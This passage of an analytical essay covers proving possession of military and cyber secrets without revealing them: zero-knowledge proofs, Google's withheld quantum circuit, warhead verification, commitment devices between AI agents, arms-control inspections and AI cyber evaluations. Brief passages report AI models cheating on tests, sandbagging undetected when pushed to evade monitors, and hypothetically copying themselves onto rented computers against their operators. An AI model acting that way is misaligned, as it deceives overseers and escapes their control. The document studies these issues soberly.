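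Cuéllar and colleagues acknowledge that the statement itself reveals some information about the flaw. The checker learns which program has the flaw, what type of flaw it is and roughly how many steps it takes to trigger. In the Heartbleed case, the checker also learned the maximum length of the malicious request and some of the kinds of instruction involved, though not that the "heartbeat" feature was involved. If the prover sets the tool to ignore features it can't handle, the checker learns that the flaw doesn't involve those features. Cuéllar and colleagues say the field still needs a formal way to measure such leaks.

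Newer systems make the checker's job much easier. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh report that one widely used type of proof, Groth16, is only 128 to 192 bytes long, and that a checker can verify a run of a million steps in less than a second. The prover can publish such a proof for anyone to check, with no exchange of messages. Producing it still takes a lot of computation. Their survey lists disclosure of exploits among the main applications, but its figures are for blockchain workloads, so they don't show how long a proof of Heartbleed would now take.

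### Google's withheld quantum circuit

The most prominent use of these newer systems so far concerns a method of attacking elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much web traffic and the signatures that authorise Bitcoin payments. A large enough quantum computer could work out a user's private key from the public one and forge those signatures. No such computer exists yet, so the practical question is how large it would have to be.

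In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, estimated that breaking a key would take far fewer quantum computing resources than earlier researchers had estimated. They reported one design with at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (the operations that largely determine the running time), and another with at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous figure, could run either design and break a key in about nine minutes if it had done half the work in advance.

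The team had always published its circuits, the detailed instructions for such attacks. This time it withheld them because it thought they might help an attacker and because replacing the cryptography will take years. But it still wanted people to believe its estimates, since a cryptocurrency community that overestimates how difficult an attack would be may put off defending itself. Google's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* says the company consulted the US government and then used a zero-knowledge proof to let others verify the result "without providing a roadmap for bad actors".

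Babbush and colleagues proved a narrow statement. The attack consists mostly of one operation, adding two points on the curve, which the computer does 28 times. They proved that they had a circuit for this operation with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and that it gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. Each addition also needs a table lookup that takes $3 \times 2^{16}$ gates, so the total for the whole attack is

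$$28 \times (2{,}700{,}000 + 3 \times 2^{16}) \approx 81 \text{ million}$$

which is within the 90 million they claimed. A second proof covers the other design.

The attack still works if the circuit is occasionally wrong, so testing a sample of inputs is enough. If the circuit failed on more than 1 percent of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most

$$0.99^{9024} \approx 2^{-130}$$

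The chance has to be this small because a cheat can test circuits in private. B sets the tests live in the example with the balls, but here the checking program generates them from the circuit, using a hash function. This stops the prover from picking easy tests, but a cheat could still try one faulty circuit after another until one passed, which would not take long at odds of one in a million. The team also published a hash of each circuit, so if it ever releases the circuits, anyone will be able to confirm that they are the ones it proved its claims about.

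Babbush and colleagues admit that the statement reveals two features of their method. Both were standard in recent work on the problem, so the team did not expect either to surprise an attacker.

#### A forged proof

About two weeks after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof of a fake circuit that seemed far better than Google's, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's checking software accepted the proof because there were mistakes in the program Google had written to test circuits and count their gates. The program didn't count a Toffoli gate if its instruction had an invalid code number, so the circuit could use almost 6 million of them. The program also let the circuit erase information in a way that a quantum computer cannot, so no quantum computer could have run it.

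The cryptography correctly proved that the faulty program had approved the circuit. Google has since fixed the mistakes, and Trail of Bits says that they do not affect Google's scientific claims. But a government that receives such a proof from a rival has to be sure that the checking program is correct, because the rival has a strong incentive to look for mistakes it can exploit. Trail of Bits found the mistakes because Google had published the program with thorough instructions, so a secret checking program would deserve much less trust.

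#### How long the secret lasted

Craig Gidney, the team member who found the improved method, reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that about two months after the announcement, a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, published circuits that need similar resources. According to *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), they need about 20 more qubits than Google's published limits but about 10 percent fewer Toffoli gates. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), the account of an open competition on the problem, reports that by September others had improved on this with a circuit of 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million gates. These comparisons are approximate, because researchers count resources in different ways and Google's unpublished circuits may be better than the limits it proved.

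The proof did not reveal the method. Schrottenloher worked it out partly from the Google team's earlier papers, one of which explained a more compact way to multiply on a quantum computer. The team knew about this weakness and did not expect the secret to last the year. But Gidney thinks such secrets would not last long in any case, because announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can make it much easier to find. Criminals and foreign governments can also learn from a proof whom to threaten for the details. Gidney now thinks the team should publish openly.

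The timing gives some support to his view. Gidney had found the method around the middle of 2025, and nobody else published it in the nine months or so before the announcement. Someone else published it within two months after. That looks like a sharp fall in persistence, but the paper on multiplication had come out only about four months before the announcement, so other researchers might soon have found the method anyway. This is also a single case, and Google made its claim publicly. If A proves something privately to B, it alerts one group of experts instead of every quantum computing researcher, though that group has the strongest reason to look for the answer.

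### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

A treaty that requires states to dismantle nuclear warheads runs into the same difficulty with a physical object. Inspectors need to know that a warhead is real and not an empty shell, but an ordinary X-ray or neutron image would show them how it works. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to compare two objects without recording such an image.

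The inspectors fire neutrons through a warhead at an array of detectors. The host country has secretly loaded each detector with a starting count chosen to cancel out the image. If a real warhead lets about 300 neutrons through to a particular detector, the host starts that detector at about 700, so that it ends at about 1,000. The host does this for every detector, so if the warhead is real, they all finish near 1,000 and the image is blank. The inspectors can't learn anything from the random variation either, because the sum of two random counts of this kind, averaging 300 and 700, varies exactly like a single count averaging 1,000.

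The inspectors need one warhead they already trust. They could pick it themselves from a missile on duty, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use with the trusted warhead and which with the one awaiting dismantlement. Suppose the second object is a fake that lets 400 neutrons through to our detector. If the host gives both sets a starting count of 700, the fake produces 1,100 and spoils the blank image. If the host prepares a special set with 600 for the fake, the inspectors have an even chance of using it with the real warhead instead, which produces 900 and also spoils the image. As with the coloured balls, repeating the test makes cheating very unlikely to go undetected.

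The team proposed detectors filled with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors have no electronics, so neither side has to worry that the other has tampered with a chip or that a memory card still holds the original image.

In 2016 Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico tested the idea on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads, in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. They could tell whether two arrangements matched without learning what either looked like. In 2018 Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian demonstrated a different method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A beam of high-energy photons makes the isotopes in an object emit radiation at characteristic energies, and the radiation then passes through a foil containing the same isotopes in amounts known only to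 the host. Inspectors can compare the combined signal with the signal from a trusted object, but they can't separate it into its parts. This experiment also used stand-ins for warheads, and it distinguished those representing genuine warheads from those representing hoaxes.

These experiments show that a zero-knowledge proof can be about physical objects as well as software. But the method proves only that two objects match, and the host has to bring out both and let inspectors in. It is also better suited to nuclear warheads than to most of the secret weapons discussed so far, because a warhead still frightens an enemy who knows it exists, and only its design needs protecting. The Allies needed to hide the very existence of their secret harbours from the Germans, so proving that two of them matched would have given the secret away.

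### What the statement gives away and what it leaves out

Suppose A proves to B that it has an exploit for a particular operating system. B then knows where to look, as it would after any hint about the product, and could afford many searches like Anthropic's $20,000 search of OpenBSD. Even if B didn't find the right flaw, it could stop using the operating system on its most important machines.

A could make the search harder by proving only that it has an exploit for at least one program on a list. Cuéllar and colleagues describe an earlier protocol that handles such claims efficiently, though its developers had tested it only on pieces of code up to 50 lines long. Searching a list of 50 programs at the OpenBSD price would cost B about a million dollars, which is still very little for a government. A vaguer claim is also less alarming, because B can't tell whether the flaw is in its missile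 command or its payroll software.

The proof also applies only to the version of the program that both sides used to check it. B may run a different version or have added protections. If B wrote the program itself, as with most air defence software, A can't state its claim without a copy, and using the copy in a proof would reveal to B that A had stolen it. An update could remove the flaw a week after the proof. A can repeat the proof for each new version to show B that the flaw survived the repairs, but each repetition would also remind B to keep searching for it.

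Some flaws are also hard to use as weapons. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw that Mythos Preview found lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the permitted memory, and Cheesecloth can be used to prove that kind of error. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be difficult to turn into a working exploit. A could give a sound proof that it knew of such a flaw, but the flaw would pose little threat to B. To demonstrate a greater threat, A would have to prove that its input takes control of the machine, and the imaginary computer in the proof would have to reproduce the real machine's defences closely enough for B to accept the result.

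Possession of a battle plan is harder to prove, because there is no program to run the plan on. The two sides could in principle agree on a computer simulation of the war, and A could prove that it had a plan that won 80 percent of the time. But the simulation would have to include everything the plan relied on. Asking for a simulation with artificial harbours would have revealed the harbours to the Germans, but without harbours in the simulation, the Allies could not have entered their plan. B would also have to supply the real positions of its own troops. And a plan might do very well by exploiting a mistake in the simulation, as the forged circuit did with Google's program.

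A proof about a single weapon therefore can't establish A's chance of winning a war, but the two sides may be able to settle without B knowing that chance exactly. In the 100-dollar dispute, A needed at least 60 dollars and B would give no more than 50. If a proof raised B's estimate of A's chance from 30 percent to just over 40, B would concede slightly more than 60 dollars and the two could settle, even though A's true chance was 80 percent.

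## Agreements that make disclosure safe

A cryptographic proof protects A by keeping the details of its secret from B. Conditional disclosure lets B learn the details, but only once B is bound to a particular agreement about how it will act and can no longer use them against A. Companies routinely do this by requiring a possible buyer to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the accounts. A court can punish a buyer that breaks the agreement, but two states on the verge of war have no such court.

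### A weak point in one of two places

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, start with a dispute over territory in which B makes an offer and A either accepts it or fights. B doesn't know whether A's army is strong or weak. A also has a weak point in one of two places, and B considers each equally likely. B can make a sneak attack on either place, whether or not the two sides go to war. If A lets B's inspectors in to measure the army's strength, the inspectors will also see where the weak point is.

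The original example uses symbols, so the numbers here are invented. A sneak attack on the right place gains B 0.1 and costs A 0.15, while an attack on the wrong place costs B 0.2. If B has to guess, it loses 0.05 on average and so doesn't try. If it knows the place, it gains 0.1 by attacking. (The attack pays once B is more than two thirds sure, so a hint that left it 60 percent sure would do no harm.)

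Suppose a strong A would win a war 70 percent of the time and a weak A 30 percent, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, and B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is strong. Either type of A would accept an offer of 0.65, which would leave B with 0.35. Only a weak A would accept 0.25. With that lower offer, B has an 80 percent chance of getting 0.75 and a 20 percent chance of a war worth 0.25 to it, for an average of 0.65. B therefore makes the low offer, and war follows whenever A is strong.

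A strong A could prevent the war by admitting the inspectors. B would then offer 0.65, but it would also attack the weak point, leaving A with 0.50. A gets 0.65 by staying silent and fighting. A weak A has no reason to disclose either, so unraveling never starts. B could promise in advance not to attack, but it would gain 0.1 by breaking that promise once its inspectors had reported.

### Devices that disclose on conditions

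DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is to let each side submit a *device*, a binding set of instructions that decides what to disclose and what to do. The two sides submit their devices at the same time, and each device can respond to the other. Suppose the target is a settlement in which A takes 0.70 if it is strong and 0.25 if it is weak, and B makes no sneak attack. A's device then works as follows:

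1. It checks whether B has submitted the matching device, which accepts this division and rules out a sneak attack.
2. If B has, it discloses everything, including the weak point, and takes the agreed share.
3. If B hasn't, it discloses nothing and goes to war.

A strong A now gets 0.70 instead of 0.65, and a weak A still gets 0.25. B gets 0.66 on average, slightly more than the 0.65 it could expect from the low offer. If B submits any other device, it has to fight A without knowing A's strength or the location of the weak point, and it gets only 0.57 on average. A must keep its secret while it punishes B, because otherwise B could obtain the secret by pretending to cooperate.

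By the general theorem, an outcome that the players could bring about together can be an equilibrium if and only if it gives each player, whatever its private information, at least as much as that player could get when the others try to keep its payoff low and hide their own secrets from it. Peaceful settlements that waste nothing meet this condition, so war is never the only possible outcome.

The theorem requires strong assumptions. The devices must bind the players and be able to recognise each other. Disclosure must be truthful, and the players must start with the same beliefs about how likely each type of player is. If the agreement involves chance, the players also need a source of random numbers that they all trust.

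But A doesn't need to be able to separate its strength from its details. The theorem holds even if each player can disclose only everything or nothing, the same restriction that leads to war in Lindsey's model. The agreement also doesn't have to discourage lying. In an earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges, players could make binding commitments but couldn't prove anything about themselves, so an agreement worked only if nobody gained by claiming to be another type. The settlement above would fail that test, because a weak A would claim to be strong and take 0.70.

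The theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but not that the players will find it. In the example, a strong A could get anything from 0.65 of the prize to all of it, depending on the equilibrium. If A sets its device to require 0.80 and B sets its own to give up no more than 0.66, the devices don't match and the two sides fight.

### Programs that read each other

A computer program that can read the other side's program could serve as a commitment device. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed how such programs could cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players gain if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. A player that changes its program loses the other's cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*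 (2025) describes these early programs as brittle because they depend on exact matches. Two programs that do the same thing but are written differently will still defect.

Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version depends on the other program's behaviour instead. With a small probability $\epsilon$, the program cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. If both players use this program, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one level of the simulation cooperates outright and every level above copies it.

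DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this to players with secrets. Their program simulates whether the other side would disclose and then keep to the agreement. The program has no access to how deep in the simulation it is running, because with that information it could cooperate in simulations and cheat in the real game.

Since the program sometimes cooperates without checking, a cheat can gain a little. Its extra gain is at most

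$$u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

where $u$ is the largest payoff in the game. If $u$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 1 percent, the limit is about 0.02. This limits what the cheat gains, not what its victim loses, and the cheat will occasionally learn the secret.

A smaller $\epsilon$ makes cheating less profitable but lengthens the simulation. The proof that the programs eventually stop relies on two successive levels cooperating outright. With $\epsilon$ at 1 percent, this takes about 10,000 levels on average, and the number of calls between programs grows exponentially with the number of levels. Raising $\epsilon$ to 10 percent reduces the average to 110 levels but raises the limit on a cheat's gain to 0.23. A practical version would at least have to avoid repeating calculations.

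### Settling by a weighted lottery

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives an example of an agreement that such devices could carry out. B first commits not to use what it learns about A's secret military technology to harm A. A then reveals the technology and its strength, and the two sides hold a lottery for the prize, in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. Both sides avoid the losses from fighting, so a strong A can expect 0.70 instead of 0.65, and B 0.30 instead of 0.25.

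For a secret such as the Normandy harbours, the lottery has to use the odds from before the disclosure. If A's chance of winning would fall from 80 to 30 percent once B knew the secret, A would accept a lottery that gave it an 80 percent chance but not one that gave it 30. B can accept the 80 percent lottery too, because it would have faced the same odds if A had kept quiet and attacked.

A lottery is useful when the two sides can't divide the prize, as with a holy site. But it requires a stronger commitment than a division does. A strong A that holds 0.70 of a divided prize has no reason to fight for more. If it loses a lottery, it has nothing, but it could expect 0.50 from a war even if B attacked its weak point. Clifton acknowledges that the loser has no reason to concede unless something commits it to the result.

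B may also prefer not to use the lottery. In the example, its average payoff is 0.62 from a lottery at the true odds, but 0.65 from the low offer, which takes advantage of weak opponents. The lottery can still be an equilibrium in DiGiovanni and Clifton's game, but peace then depends on B believing that A's device would go to war if B refused, which would reduce B's payoff to 0.57.

### Checking the program and enforcing the promise

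DiGiovanni and Clifton say that, when they wrote, neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to make commitments that their theorem requires. They present it as an ideal for research to work towards.

One obstacle is proving that the program A shows B is the one A actually runs. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that a player may change its code after an inspection, and that the other side may not be able to inspect all of it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) says that having to reveal source code may be impractical. For an AI system, even a perfect copy might not be enough, because other copies could be running outside the agreement.

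If A's private information is in the code, showing the program may also let B read that information before committing to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate parts of the program, so that A can show the strategy without the information.

They also suggest that AI systems could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies could inspect each other completely but couldn't act outside the box. The copies would work out what each side's device required and report only the result. If a copy tried to send out information that the other side's device had withheld, the box would delete everything inside it. In the example, the copies could report only that A should take 0.70. B would learn that A was strong, but only B's copy would know about the weak point, and that copy would never leave the box.

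Human inspectors can't offer this protection, because they leave with what they have learned. But the box has to be secure, and both sides have to be sure that it is. DiGiovanni and Clifton emphasise that the copies make all the decisions, so the box is not a mediator. Someone still has to build the box, and a mistake like the ones in Google's checking program could let a copy send the secret out.

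Without such a box, B has to restrain itself for as long as the weak point exists. In the example, any penalty larger than 0.1 would deter B from attacking, if someone could impose it. States have to rely largely on reputation, which works only if the players are patient and can monitor each other accurately, as *Conditional Recall* notes. A would notice a sneak attack, but might never notice B using the same knowledge to decide which weapons to buy. A can reduce the danger by repairing the weak point while the agreement holds, but some weaknesses take decades to repair.

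Some private information may also be too complicated to disclose. Clifton gives the example of two vast future civilisations run by AI. Finding out how willing one of them was to fight might require computationally intensive simulations of what it would do in many situations, and the other might not be able to verify that it had received the real information. Conditional disclosure can't help if disclosure is computationally infeasible.

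Clifton also doubts that the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) would be able to use these methods. They might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they could examine an opponent's inner workings or design a more transparent successor. Designing one might also take so long that they risked falling behind a rival. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that systems trained by different developers may not understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. A little early evidence comes from games in which language models can read each other's programs. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, these experiments have found both cooperation and deception.

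Perfect commitment and disclosure would remove the problem of private information, but small steps toward them could make conflict worse. Clifton warns that a greater ability to make commitments may encourage threats, or lead two sides to commit to incompatible demands.

### A trusted third party

A and B could instead ask an outsider to inspect A's army and tell B only that A's chance of winning is 70 percent. This requires no devices, and B never learns where A's weak point is. But A has to trust the outsider not to reveal the weak point, and B has to trust the outsider not to exaggerate A's strength.

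A can accept the inspection without complete confidence in the outsider. In the example, a settlement at 0.70 gives A 0.05 more than fighting, and A would lose 0.15 from a leak, so it should accept if the chance of a leak is less than one in three. If A would lose 0.50, the chance has to be less than one in ten. A therefore needs a more trustworthy outsider when its secret is more valuable.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider a similar role for outsiders in arms control. An international body could inspect a country's weapons and report only whether it was complying with a treaty. In principle this would reassure the other side without exposing anything else, but a government may fear that the inspectors will miss its rival's cheating, or that its rival's spies will join them. American intelligence reportedly penetrated UNSCOM, the United Nations commission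 that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War.

### Why inspections are hard to agree

Coe and Vaynman mainly ask why arms control is so rare when it would save both sides money. They argue that governments refuse to admit inspectors because inspectors also learn things that would help in a war, just as they learn about the weak point in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example. The usual answer, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, doesn't explain this refusal, because inspectors with enough access could detect cheating.

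An agreement then has to meet two requirements. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating. Suppose a country that cheats for a year has a 30 percent chance of completing a weapon worth 25 to it, the attempt costs 1, and losing the treaty's benefits would cost it 10. It loses those benefits if it completes the weapon, which everyone then sees, or if inspectors catch it trying. If they catch unsuccessful attempts with probability $\tau$, the country complies when

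$$10\,(0.3 + 0.7\tau) \geq 0.3 \times 25 - 1$$

or when $\tau$ is at least one half.

But the inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack than keep the treaty. If it would attack once $\tau$ reaches 40 percent, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides. If inspections revealed only whether the other side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both sides can arm.

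Their first case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office in charge of both protecting him and hiding the weapons programmes. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. American leaders took Iraq's resistance as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

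The recordings are good evidence that Iraq saw the danger. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without this danger the two sides would have made a deal and avoided the 2003 war, but this is less certain. They argue that thorough inspection was possible, citing the American-led team that established the truth after the invasion. But that team worked under a military occupation, and it isn't clear that anything less would have satisfied Washington.

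Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. Its naval minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how little Britain had, it would have doubted Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

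The best evidence that better inspection methods can help comes from the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The treaty allowed much narrower inspections. Like the methods for comparing warheads, a sensor at one missile factory checked only one thing, whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, and it didn't reveal the technical details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk, because they had concluded that their military objected to inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

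Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure is the total cost of the arms races, including any spending that the fear of inspections did not cause. Other explanations put politics first. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the problem of proving compliance matters. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) claims, from an American hawk's perspective, that China and Russia want to overturn the stability that the United States wants to preserve.

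Politics can also end inspections that both sides once considered safe. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and a year later suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. A government that withdraws from such arrangements can stop disclosing information, but the other side keeps what it has already learned.

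Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, tested the idea more broadly on 24 military technologies. They asked how easy it is to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. They also asked how widely armed forces and the economy use it, which affects how much else inspectors will see. Nuclear technology has few uses, but its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, so inspectors have to look closely but see little else. That helps explain why many countries have accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear plants.

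Agreements are least likely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread. Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 in this "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. This supports the theory, but Vaynman and Volpe made the classifications themselves, and some of the technologies may be uncontrolled for other reasons.

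Vaynman and Volpe also disagree with part of the explanation that Vaynman gave earlier with Coe. Coe and Vaynman attribute the missile agreements of the 1970s to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise a change in how the missiles were launched. In the early 1960s, military and civilian rockets used similar launch pads, but by the end of the decade the Soviet Union was putting its military missiles in hardened silos. American analysts could then tell the two apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

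Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too, because inspectors would need to see a system's inner workings to learn its purpose. They suggest agreements for such technologies about what states do instead of what they possess. States would not have to open secret systems to inspection, but they would learn of another state's violation only after it had caused harm.

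## How much of an AI system's strength would depend on secrecy

Inspectors who looked inside a military AI system could learn things that would help their own side in a war. How much the owner would lose depends on what makes the system strong. An advanced AI system, or a state or company using one, could draw on four kinds of strength.

| Strength | What an informed rival could do | Disclosure loss |
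|---|---|---|
| Computing power and money | Build its own, block purchases of chips, attack the buildings | Usually small |
| General skill, such as finding software flaws or planning | Strengthen its defences everywhere, try to copy the skill | Small to moderate |
| A single product, such as an exploit or a war plan | Repair the flaw, move its forces | Large |
| Knowledge of a weakness in the rival's own systems | Repair the weakness | Large, sometimes total |

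This ranking is conjecture, based on how other kinds of secret have fared. It is firmest for computing power, about which much is already public. Satellites can photograph data centres, and analysts can estimate how much computing goes on inside, though not which programs are running. A state with more computers than its rival can let the rival count them without making them less useful, much as Buckner could with his troops at Munfordville.

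The ranking could change for an AI system acting against the people who run it. Such a system might have secretly copied itself onto rented computers. Its developers could switch those computers off once they found them, so even computing power would have a large disclosure loss for this system.

### Spending an exploit to show a skill

If A has a secret-producing skill, what it loses by showing B an exploit depends on whether it can find a replacement in time. Suppose the exploit adds 20 percentage points to A's chance of winning, and B is sure to repair the flaw once it has seen it. If $g$ is the chance that A finds an equally good replacement before a war, the expected disclosure loss is

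$$20 \times (1 - g)$$

With years to prepare and an AI system that finds flaws quickly, $g$ might be 80 percent and the loss only 4 points. If war is a week away and $g$ is 20 percent, the loss is 16 points. B has also learned that A can probably find more flaws, which B can't repair without knowing where they are. But if the target has only one usable way in, $g$ is zero, however skilled A is.

A can also demonstrate the skill without giving up anything, by using it on a target built for the purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has two such targets, which it calls cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network that an attacker can take over completely in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system.

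Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found thousands of software flaws, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for a newer version of the model.

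| Model | The Last Ones, completed | Cooling Tower, completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 | None in the first report |

These are small samples. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would complete the range in three or fewer of ten attempts about 17 percent of the time, so the improvement from 3 to 6 could be partly luck. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier GPT-5.5 result of 2 in 10. The completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had managed it before.

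Both ranges are easier than most real targets. The networks are small and undefended, the model starts with access to them, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It is planning ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

### The Critical classification of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has since made a stronger claim about one of its own models. The company classifies models by how much harm they could do, and requires extra safeguards even during development for those at the "Critical" level. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first OpenAI model classified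 at that level.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra first scored 100 percent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days that were not part of it. In separate work with experts, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

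OpenAI said it was reporting the two zero-days to the software's maintainers. It was therefore giving up two exploits while publishing evidence that the model could find more.

The security company Irregular, in cooperation with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The flaws Astra found included one in a widely used database system and one in an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular withheld the products' names because the flaws might still be present.

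| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the predicted difficulty is only a rough guide. Irregular says the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI describes the browser and operating system in its own tests as hardened. The two companies tested different things and may mean different things by "hardened", but a rival would care a great deal about which description fits its own networks.

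OpenAI had some incentive to exaggerate, because it sells the model and a high rating helps advertise it. But the classification also had a commercial downside, because the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release and restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. Like mobilising an army, these sacrifices are somewhat better evidence than an announcement alone.

### What a test result tells a rival

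In the 100-dollar dispute, A and B can settle if a test raises B's estimate of A's chance of winning from 30 percent to just over 40 percent. Suppose B thinks that A is either highly skilled, with an 80 percent chance of winning, or ordinary, with a 20 percent chance. B puts the chance that A is highly skilled at one in six, so its overall estimate is 30 percent.

Suppose A now takes a test that highly skilled states pass 90 percent of the time and ordinary ones 30 percent. If A passes, B should raise its estimate of the probability that A is highly skilled to 37.5 percent, and of A's chance of winning to 42.5 percent. That is enough for a settlement, even though B still thinks A is probably ordinary.

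The test has to be one that ordinary states usually fail. If they passed it 80 percent of the time, A's success would raise B's estimate only to 31 percent. Tests of AI models quickly go out of date in this way. On AISI's set of cyber tasks, which are shorter than its ranges, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit on how much text it could process. Once several rivals can do that, the tasks no longer distinguish between them.

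Results on old models go out of date too. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a year-old result would understate this length by a factor of nearly six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the trend predicted.

Scores can also be too high, because models sometimes cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's finding that five models cheated unprompted in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of cyber test runs. A rival that saw only the scores might credit a model with attacks it hadn't carried out.

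A low score can also mislead. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately perform badly without being detected. The company did not report that Astra does this on its own. But a state that wanted to look weak, as China did in Korea in 1950, could instruct its model to fail. Success on a well-run test is therefore more informative than failure, because it is easier to hide an ability than to fake one.

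Even an honest score measures only A's skill at one kind of task. To estimate the chance of winning, B would also need to know whether A had access to the networks that matter, how well B's defenders would respond, and how much a successful attack would affect the fighting. No published test measures these things for an actual conflict between states.

### A surprise strategy in the game of Go

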